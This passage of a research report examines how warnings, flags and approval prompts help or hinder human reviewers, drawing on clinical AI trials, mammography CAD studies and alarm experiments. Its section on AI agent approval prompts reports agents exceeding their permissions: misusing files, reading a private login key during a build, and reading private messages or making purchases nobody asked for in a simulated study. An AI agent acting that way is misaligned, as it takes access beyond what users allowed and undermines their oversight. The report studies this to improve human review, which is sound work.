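A doctor with several records open can write a sensible order in the wrong one. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a case in which someone ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after mistaking the baby's record for the mother's. The baby's name in the system was "MC [male child] Jane Doe".

*Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* cites studies in which more than 99.9% of orders were for the right patient. That rate would still leave around 600,000 wrong-patient orders a year in the US. A pop-up with the question "Is this the right patient?" on every order would therefore be unnecessary more than 999 times out of 1,000.

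A photograph of the patient lets the doctor check who an order is for without stopping work. The same study covered about 2.6 million orders for 71,851 patients and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of an apparent wrong-patient order in a children's hospital system when the record had a photograph.

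Neither study assigned photographs at random. Patients without a photograph may have arrived in an emergency, when staff were more rushed, although Rzewnicki and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of the order.

The "retract-and-reorder" measure also misses wrong-patient orders that clinicians don't notice themselves. It counts orders that a clinician cancels and soon places again for another patient, which is a sign that the first order was for the wrong person. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, list it among the main automated methods for finding these errors.

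### AI warnings in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI warnings on a much larger scale. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult reads their notes during the visit and warns them about likely errors.

AI Consult checks human decisions, not AI outputs. The clinician writes the notes, makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment, and the AI is only the detector. In the patient-message example, an AI also writes the draft.

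WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow box appeared with a prompt to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day.

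The first version of the tool gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the tool. The advice led to no changes in 62% of them. Clinicians acted on more than half of the tool's harmful advice, but when their own notes contained a risk, the advice reduced it in only 118 of 666 cases. Clinicians therefore seem to have been more likely to adopt the tool's mistakes than to use its advice to correct their own.

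The second version runs automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis and moves on, the software sends the record to a language model. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-4o from August 2024. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can ignore.
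- Red means a serious concern and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, though the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda first considered running the check only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back. So a warning just before submission can come too late if the reviewer has already committed to the decision.

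### Fewer errors, but not at first

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool in early 2025. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

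These are the shares of visits with a clinically meaningful error after the first month:

| Type of error | Without warnings | With warnings | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The error rates are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and its figures for how many visits it takes to prevent one error. They depend heavily on the physicians' standards, and two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

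The drop in history errors may partly reflect a change in what clinicians wrote down. The physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. Some may have already been asking the right questions and just started recording the answers. Even so, the tool clearly prompted people to fill gaps. Penda had told the model what a complete record should contain and, for example, that missing vital signs called for a red alert.

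The warnings probably had only a small effect on tests because the detector was poor at identifying testing errors. Visits that ended with a red rating for tests had testing errors 29% of the time, about the same as visits that ended green (31%), so the colours were not useful for spotting them. The detector was better at judging treatment, where 68% of visits that ended red had an error, but a green rating was still weak reassurance because 34% of visits that ended green had one too.

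Penda also tracked how many visits ended with an unresolved red alert. The tool ran in the background for clinicians who weren't shown its alerts, so the two groups could be compared. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended this way. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't.

Unresolved alerts fell by half, but actual errors fell much less, partly because the detector missed many errors and flagged some decisions that the physicians considered acceptable. Clinicians may also have been able to clear some alerts by adding a line to the notes without changing the treatment. An organisation that counted only resolved alerts would therefore overestimate the benefit.

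The clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check of any kind came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, but did not fall in the other group.

In the first month after the alerts were turned on, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily be chance. The software was slow, and red alerts didn't always appear. That month, the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another breathing check for an infant who later died. Reviewers couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

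Penda then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to help, and showed each person how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. It had also made the tool faster and adjusted its thresholds. The study can't separate the effects of these changes, but a clinic that installed the same tool without them should expect a smaller benefit.

The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At that rate, preventing one treatment error took about 48 minutes of clinicians' time, although that time also prevented other kinds of errors.

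### The later trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised trial that tested whether patients did better. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included deaths and symptoms that hadn't cleared up.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. The 23% decrease that WEMU reports is in the odds of failure after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, and the data are compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. So the trial doesn't establish a benefit to patients or rule out a modest one. One of its authors told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment failures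 are so rare in primary care.

Reviewers again rated the work of clinicians with the tool more highly, with about 1.7 times the odds of judging a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate. But the trial found no clear difference in several specific decisions, such as whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. The notes may therefore have improved more than the care did.

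An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28%. The trial offered no extra incentives to act on the alerts.

The added time may be smaller than the 2025 study suggests, since the median consultation in the trial took 11 minutes in both groups. The AI cost about four cents per patient.

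These results apply only partly to AI drafts. GPT-4o was checking for human errors, whereas a model that checks another model's draft may make some of the same mistakes. Penda's clinicians had also examined the patient and formed a view before the warning appeared. Someone reviewing a draft may not have formed a view, which could make them more likely to accept both good and bad warnings.

### Slips and mistaken beliefs

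Psychologists distinguish slips, in which people do something they didn't intend, from mistakes, in which they carry out the wrong plan. A doctor who orders a drug for the wrong patient has made a slip and will usually correct it when they see the right name or face. Asking a clerk to retype a doubtful answer also works because it gives the clerk a chance to correct a slip.

Retyping doesn't help someone who believes the wrong answer. A clinician who thinks a viral infection needs antibiotics will confirm the prescription every time the form requires it. The warning has to supply a fact or rule that the clinician doesn't know or has forgotten, and the clinician has to accept it. AI Consult did this with some success, but clinicians seldom followed its advice completely, even when the advice was nearly always sound.

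A clinician who sends the draft with 10 mg has made something close to a slip. They never decided on 10 mg, and would probably change it at once if they saw the 5 mg in the record. A clinician who agrees that the patient can wait a week may believe it. A brief flag could therefore prevent a large share of the dose errors, while the Penda results suggest a reduction of perhaps 10% to 20% in errors of judgement.

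### The cost of a stronger barrier

Designers can make warnings harder to get past so that fewer are ignored, but false alarms then do more harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. One of them tested a near hard stop on ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong. Four patients needed the drugs immediately despite this danger, and the alert caused clinically important delays in their treatment.

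Even an alert that changes behaviour as intended can have bad effects. In another study in the review, a hospital introduced an alert to shorten preventive antibiotic use in heart surgery, and surgical site infections increased afterwards.

In the clinic example, the detector flags 130 drafts, 95 of which are correct. If each flag were a hard stop that took five minutes to clear, the clinic would spend nearly eight hours on correct replies, and some patients would wait longer for an urgent answer. A hard stop makes more sense for an appointment on 31 April, because no correct reply contains that date. For a doubtful dose, the clinician should be able to override the warning by giving a short reason, and changing the dose should take no more effort than keeping it.

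## Do false alarms and unflagged errors cancel the gain?

The clinic example assumes that false alarms don't change how clinicians treat real flags, and that clinicians check unflagged drafts as carefully as they did before the warnings. Experiments cast doubt on both assumptions. People respond more slowly to an alarm that often sounds for no reason, and they may take the lack of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong. The harm from this reassurance depends mainly on recall. A modest loss of care on unflagged drafts can wipe out the benefit if the detector finds only a fifth of the errors, but not if it finds most of them.

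### Acting on an alarm and relying on its silence

People can depend on an alarm by acting when it sounds, or by doing nothing while it is silent. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls these responses compliance and reliance. He had suggested the distinction after an earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). Complying with a false alarm leads to commission errors, and relying on silence when the alarm has missed a problem leads to omission errors.

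In theory, false alarms should weaken only compliance, and missed problems should weaken only reliance. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, a family has reason to doubt it when it sounds, but not when it stays silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key when the needle left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 scored trials. Some students had no alarm and some had a perfect one. The others had an alarm that made 32 mistakes, either all false alarms or all missed failures, and they knew which kind to expect.

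| Alarm | Agreed with a real alarm | Time to report those failures | Ability to tell failures from normal readings ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 96% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | 93% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| 32 missed failures | 100% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm sometimes went off falsely took about four times as long to respond to a real alarm as students with a perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They still wrongly reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms, and they were worse at detecting failures than students who had no alarm.

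Compliance and reliance were not fully independent. The alarm that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. Yet during those silences they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge. Misses also hurt tracking but didn't slow the response to a real alarm. False alarms therefore weakened both compliance and reliance, while misses weakened only reliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, and so may damage trust in the whole system.

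Relying less on the detector has an advantage for reviewers, because they will keep checking drafts it doesn't flag. Students using the alarm that missed failures relied on it only 5% of the time when it was wrongly silent, but they did worse on the other task as a result. In a clinic, the extra checking would take time.

Each group had only about eight students, and real errors are much rarer than the failures in this task. But the alarm used in the false-alarm group had a precision of 56%, twice that of the detector in the clinic example.

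### Correct drafts that reviewers spoil

In the clinic example, warnings prevent 14 errors from escaping and produce 95 false alarms. If clinicians changed a correct dose after 15% of those false alarms, they would introduce as many errors as the warnings prevented. At the students' rate of 35%, they would introduce 33. That rate is probably too high for doses, because a clinician can compare two numbers much more easily than a student could read that gauge. It may be more realistic for questions of judgement.

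Experience can help people resist false alarms, but not reliably. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. These are the shares of ratings that called a scan unremarkable when the AI had marked something harmless:

| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
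|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Each figure comes from only 30 ratings. The very experienced readers seem to have ignored the false marks, whereas wrong suggestions badly misled the very experienced mammogram readers described earlier, possibly because a mark only shows a reader where to look, while the mammogram readers saw a suggested answer.

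### Mammograms that the computer didn't mark

The best-known evidence on unflagged errors comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image. A UK trial of a CAD tool for breast screening had found no significant effect on how many cancers readers caught. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what happened when the tool failed. The trial included only about 16 cancers on which it had failed, so they assembled 60 new cases. Thirty of these contained cancer, and the tool had failed to mark 20 of those correctly.

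Twenty readers examined the cases with the tool's output. When they caught surprisingly few cancers, the researchers recruited 19 other readers to examine the same cases without it.

| What the tool did | Cancers | Caught without the tool | Caught with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 46% | 21% |

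When the tool left a mammogram blank, its users caught less than half as many cancers as the readers who worked alone. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the images. When those six are excluded, tool users caught 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers working alone caught 54%.

The readers weren't randomly assigned to use the tool, so some of the gap may come from differences between the groups. The readers with the tool also caught fewer of the cancers it had marked, and they sent slightly fewer healthy women for further tests. They may have been more reluctant to call anyone back, but that alone wouldn't easily explain why the gap was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and nine for marked ones.

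The readers' expectations may have mattered as much as the tool. They had all used it in the earlier trial, where it missed around 30% of the cancers, and nobody told them it would now miss two thirds. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than before because fewer were distracting. Dixon's students, by contrast, knew that their alarm would miss failures, and they caught almost all of the failures it missed.

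A clinic could make the same mistake after changing the model that writes its drafts. If the new model's errors are harder to detect, recall will fall, but the clinicians will see only that there are fewer flags and might conclude that the drafts have improved.

### Why a missing mark misleads

People can miss unflagged errors without being lazy. *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes several ways a reader can miss a cancer. The reader may stop searching too soon, or may dismiss something suspicious because the tool didn't mark it, although the designers meant the marks only as a guide to where to look. The reader may also start to demand stronger signs of cancer before acting on anything the tool hasn't marked.

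False alarms can also cause missed errors even when the reader doesn't trust the tool too much. Working out why the tool marked a harmless spot takes time and attention away from the rest of the image, so a reader who thinks the tool is poor can still miss a cancer.

An average can hide these effects. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises a later analysis, *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013). CAD raised the share of cancers caught by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy cases, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. A mediocre detector may therefore do the most harm to the performance of a clinic's most careful reviewers.

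Modern AI misses much less, so people's reliance on it does less harm. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, doctors read images from a swallowed camera with and without an AI model that drew boxes around possible lesions. They found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions with the model, compared with 86.4% without it. They found none of the lesions that the model hadn't boxed, but this hardly mattered because there were at most 18 of them.

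*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied second readers who could see a first reader's opinion. The second readers missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 32 of these, the first reader had missed it too. In the other 13, an AI first reader had marked the cancer and the second reader rejected the mark. Most of the missed cancers had therefore not been flagged, though those cancers may have been hard to see whatever the first reader's opinion.

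There is less evidence on text. Students in Lyell's study caught far fewer unsafe drugs when the alert appeared on another drug. The experiment by MIT and Accenture left some planted errors unhighlighted, but there is no published result for those errors.

### How much care can reviewers lose?

The formula from the start of the report shows how far the catch rate on unflagged errors can fall before warnings stop helping. Without warnings, reviewers catch a share $d_0$ of all errors. With warnings, they catch $r d_1 + (1-r)u$. Setting the two equal and solving for $u$ gives the break-even catch rate:

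$$u^* = d_0 - \frac{r(d_1 - d_0)}{1 - r}.$$

If $u$ falls below $u^*$, more errors escape with warnings than without them. With the clinic's values of $d_0 = 0.4$ and $d_1 = 0.8$, the break-even rate depends on recall as follows:

| Recall | Break-even catch rate on unflagged errors |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Below zero, so unreachable |

A detector with a recall of 0.2 loses its whole benefit if clinicians go from catching four in ten unflagged errors to three in ten. With a recall of 0.7, some benefit would remain even if clinicians stopped reading unflagged drafts altogether, since 22 of the 50 errors would escape, compared with 30 without warnings.

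The formula can also give the lowest recall that makes a detector worth having, for a given reaction to silence:

$$r_{\min} = \frac{d_0 - u}{d_1 - u}.$$

In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, $d_0$ was about 0.51, $d_1$ was 0.92 and $u$ was 0.22, so a detector would need a recall of about 41% to break even. The checker in the cardiology audit caught an estimated 39% of wrong claims, so it would be close to the point where warnings do more harm than good. This test is pessimistic because the students' low $u$ may partly reflect distraction by a false alarm.

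Using a single value of $d_0$ overstates the margin, because the errors a detector misses tend to be harder for people too, as they were for the unaided mammogram readers. Suppose the detector's recall is 0.2 and clinicians would have caught 60% of the flagged errors on their own. If $d_0$ is 0.4 overall, they would have caught 35% of the unflagged errors. The break-even rate is still 30%, so their catch rate on unflagged errors can fall by only five percentage points, instead of ten, before the gain is gone.

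Dixon's results suggest that telling people what the detector doesn't check is an easy way to protect $u$. A line like "Doses checked against the medication list. Advice and missing information not checked." would give clinicians less reason to treat an unflagged draft as safe. But it is still a general notice, so its effect may fade as people stop reading it.

### Warnings that people stop seeing

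Lack of trust can't explain every ignored warning. People can also pay less attention to a warning as it is repeated, even when every warning is correct, which is called habituation. False alarms give them a separate reason to stop responding.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to measure habituation over a five-day working week. People paid less attention to computer security warnings as they saw them repeatedly, and their attention only partly recovered between workdays. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment, in which people became much less likely to heed permission warnings when installing apps on their phones.

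Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in both experiments. A standard box headed "Possible error" looks the same every time. A clinic may get some variety just by showing the two conflicting values in each flag, because "10 mg / 5 mg" looks different from "twice a day / once a day".

In medicine, researchers usually measure how often clinicians override alerts. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, found rates between 49% and 96% across earlier studies. A high rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless, since even a perfect reviewer in the clinic example would override 95 of the 130 flags, or 73%. A high rate is a bad sign when the alerts are mostly right, as the red ones were at Penda Health, or when people override them without looking, as Wisconsin's election inspectors seem to have done.

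Browser warnings show that people don't always become numb. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, repeat a common claim that people click through more than 90% of warnings about a website's security certificate. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, found much lower rates when they analysed more than 25 million real warnings in two browsers:

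| Warning | Firefox users who continued anyway | Chrome users who continued anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Malware or phishing | about 10% | about 25% |
| Security certificate | about 33% | 70% |

Most people turned back at three of the four kinds of warning. Users of the two browsers turned back at certificate warnings at different rates, which suggests that design matters, although the browsers have different users. But people usually lose very little by leaving a suspicious website, whereas a clinician who heeds a flag has to stop, check the record and perhaps rewrite the reply. Clinicians would therefore probably heed flags less often than these rates suggest.

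### Approval prompts from AI agents

People who use AI agents now see many warnings. An agent may ask the user for permission before it edits a file or runs a command. Wang and colleagues found this kind of approval in 15 of 21 agent systems on the market. The prompts usually depend on the type of action, not on any sign that something is wrong, so most prompts probably concern harmless actions.

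Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Just under half of these said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved requests by default. These are self-reports, so the true figures may be worse.

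Attention faded less for some requests than for others. About three quarters of participants said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention as long as the prompt makes clear which requests are dangerous.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. Like an override rate, this number is hard to interpret alone. If 95% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 95%.

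There is clearer evidence that approval sometimes fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports in which agents had misused files or could have done so. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, for example by switching the prompts off. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't give enough information for a good decision. For example, a prompt might show an ordinary command to build a program without showing that the build will also read the user's private login key.

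We can't tell from these reports how often approval fails, because nobody counted the sessions in which it worked. They do show that some people stop reading the prompts, while others read a prompt and can't tell what the command will do. Fewer prompts might help the first group but won't help the second.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether cutting the number of prompts helps. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

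| How the system handled permission | Prompts per person | Prompted overreach that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model chose which actions to ask about | 10.0 | 46% |
| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

The model triggered prompts for all seven overreaching actions and only three legitimate ones, so its precision was 70%, compared with 39% when the system prompted people about every action. Yet people didn't reject more of the overreaching actions. The session was probably too short for fatigue to set in, so there was little fatigue for fewer prompts to reduce. The prompts also described each action neutrally, without explaining what was wrong with it.

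The 67% is harder to compare because people who had banned a type of action never saw a prompt about it, which left the more permissive people to answer. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. Even with the rules, 60% of the overreaching actions still went ahead. Most people had set nearly all their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. When the system asked about everything, 88% of people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

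Another approach is to make mistakes reversible, so that people need fewer warnings. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. The system prompts the user in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a password, which nobody can undo. A clinic could hold replies for a few minutes after a clinician presses send, but this would help only if a person or program checked them again.

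### How many false alarms are too many?

No single false-alarm rate is right for every detector. According to Dixon and colleagues, the right rate depends mainly on how common real problems are, how much harm errors do and how much benefit correct responses bring. A rough rule for reviewers is to compare the effort of checking a flag with the harm that the check prevents.

Let $k$ be the cost of checking one flag and $L$ the cost of one escaped error. A real flag raises the chance of catching the error from $d_0$ to $d_1$, so it saves $(d_1 - d_0)L$ on average. A false alarm saves nothing. Flags are therefore worth their cost if

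$$\text{precision} > \frac{k}{(d_1 - d_0)\,L}.$$

Suppose a check takes two minutes, and the clinic would spend an hour of staff time to prevent one wrong dose. With $d_1 - d_0 = 0.4$, precision must be above 2/24, or about 8%, and the example's 27% is well above that.

The rarer the errors are, the fewer false alarms it takes to push precision below that level. This table shows the largest share of correct drafts that a detector with a recall of 0.7 could flag and still be worth its cost:

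| Drafts with an error | Error worth an hour to prevent | Error worth ten minutes to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3.7% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.35% |

If a better model makes errors ten times rarer, the detector has to become about ten times more selective to remain worthwhile. If a clinic keeps the same detector through several upgrades of the drafting model, the burden of false alarms could eventually outweigh the benefit of the errors it catches.

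The rule fails for the most serious errors. If preventing an overdose is worth ten hours of staff time, the rule would allow flagging every draft. But this assumes that $d_1$ stays at 0.8, and clinicians would soon stop checking flags that appeared on every draft. For dangerous errors, the limit on false alarms depends on how many flags people will keep taking seriously, which can't be calculated from the time each check takes.

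Minor warnings should look different from serious ones. If the clinic flags awkward phrasing in the same style as a wrong dose, every needless flag on a greeting makes the next flag on a dose easier to ignore. Quicker checks also help. Showing both doses side by side might cut the check from two minutes to ten seconds, and the clinic could then tolerate many more false alarms, at least until clinicians began to ignore them.

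## How can an organisation test whether its own warning works?

The catch rates in the clinic example come from students, translators and simulated tasks, and rates in a real clinic could be different enough to change the answer. A clinic can measure its own rates by giving the warning to some reviewers and not others, then counting the errors each group misses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a related test, in which AI companies hide deliberate flaws in their agents' work to see whether human reviewers find them, and reports that no company has yet published such a test.

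### Running the trial

Before the test, the organisation has to write down what counts as an escaped error, so that nobody can pick a more convenient definition after seeing the results. The clinic might count any reply that, as sent, gives a dose different from the patient's current prescription. By that definition, a clinician who corrects the dose in one sentence but leaves the wrong dose in another has let the error through.

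Next, the organisation needs errors to count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies track defects that turn up later in AI-generated work, recording how serious they are, how long they took to surface and what kind of human review the work had. These are real errors, but the count leaves out any that nobody noticed.

The alternative is to plant errors. An expert checks a set of drafts and changes one thing in each, so the clinic gets a known number of wrong doses, invented test results, missing instructions and bad advice. Someone else should check the changes. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, altered 34 of an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos but had to discard eight because the experts had no clear consensus or needed knowledge from outside the video to spot the error.

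The real detector should then run on every draft. If the organisers decide by hand which errors to flag, they are choosing the recall themselves.

The clinic should withhold warnings from randomly chosen reviewers, not from randomly chosen drafts. Reviewers who are used to flags may take a missing flag as a sign that the draft is fine, which would make the warning look better than it is. With few reviewers, chance could put most of the fast ones in one group. To prevent this, Sarti and colleagues ranked their translators by speed in a practice task and spread each speed group across the versions of the text.

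For reviewers without warnings, the detector should run silently, as it did at Penda Health. The organisation can then compare the errors flagged for reviewers who saw warnings with those the detector would have flagged for the others. It can also estimate how many edits the flags prompted, as in the translation study.

Everyone then works through their normal queue with their normal deadlines. Afterwards, an auditor checks the finished versions without knowing which group each draft came from.

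### What to count

The trial needs four results, because a bad warning can do well on any one of them.

| Result | A bad warning that would do well |
|---|---|
| Catch rate for flagged errors | One that makes reviewers reject every draft |
| Catch rate for unflagged errors | One that nobody notices, which leaves this rate unchanged |
| Share of correct drafts left intact | One that everybody ignores |
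| Time per draft | One that makes reviewers trust the drafts and skim them |

A reviewer who rejected all 1,000 drafts in the example would catch all 50 errors. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted approvals of harmless requests as well as approvals of unsafe ones. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so an AI reviewer that complains about everything could score as well as a discerning one.

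Dong and colleagues measured how often 12 experts disagreed with altered and sound scores that Gemini 3 Flash had given to videos. The experts had already rated the videos themselves when they saw the AI's scores. They knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. They disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the sound ones.

The experts caught 29% of scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A clinic that plants only obvious errors will therefore overestimate its catch rate. Clinics should report results separately for each kind and severity of error.

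In that study, "caught" meant that an expert gave the AI's score a low agreement rating. The expert did not have to correct the score. A clinician can doubt a draft and still send it, so the clinic should count the errors that remain in the final text.

### How many errors the trial needs

Suppose that reviewers miss 60% of errors without the warning, as in the clinic example, and the clinic wants to be able to detect a fall to 40%. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be these two rates. The usual approximation for the number of errors needed in each group is

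$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The answer is about 94 errors per group.

The main reason to plant errors is that finding enough naturally occurring ones takes a lot of checking. If one draft in twenty is wrong, each group would need about 1,900 drafts to include 94 errors, and somebody would have to check every draft to find them.

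The formula treats every error as independent, but a careful reviewer will catch more than a careless one. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between reviewers. If each reviewer sees $m$ errors, the clinic has to multiply $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten errors per reviewer and $\rho = 0.1$, the multiplier is 1.9, so the trial needs about 180 errors, or 18 reviewers, per group.

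One estimate of $\rho$ comes from airport security. At many airports, software projects images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That implies a $\rho$ of only about 0.02, which would cut the clinic's requirement to roughly 115 errors per group. But certified screeners mostly do well, which leaves little room for their scores to differ, so 0.1 is a safer assumption for clinicians.

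The same result is a reason not to use the trial to judge individuals. Ten errors per person can show whether a warning helps a group, but are far too few to show who is a good reviewer.

A drop in the catch rate for unflagged errors is harder to detect. If the warning cut this rate from 40% to 20%, the trial would need nearly 80 unflagged errors per group to detect the drop, before allowing for differences between reviewers. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% would take about 350 per group. If the detector's recall is 0.7, a random mix of 180 errors would include only 54 that it missed. The clinic should therefore plant extra errors of the kinds its detector tends to miss, then weight the results to reflect the normal mix of errors.

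### When errors are too common

Planting 180 errors at the natural rate of one in twenty would still take 3,600 drafts per group. Putting an error in every fifth draft would cut this to 900, but would also change how people review.

Psychologists have studied this problem by having people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change. Smaller studies found larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

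If clinicians behave similarly, a trial full of errors will overstate both how well they catch errors and how often they reject correct drafts. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Clinicians rarely get such feedback in normal work, so the trial shouldn't provide it either.

A high error rate also makes each flag more likely to be right. If one draft in five were wrong, 64% of the flags in the clinic example would be right instead of 27%, so reviewers would have good reason to take them more seriously than in normal work.

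Planting errors to measure reviewers' performance can also improve it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a rare letter T among Ls. Mixing in extra images that contained a T, with feedback after each, helped them find more of the original Ts. In a second experiment, students searched for both T and O. When all the extra images contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other.

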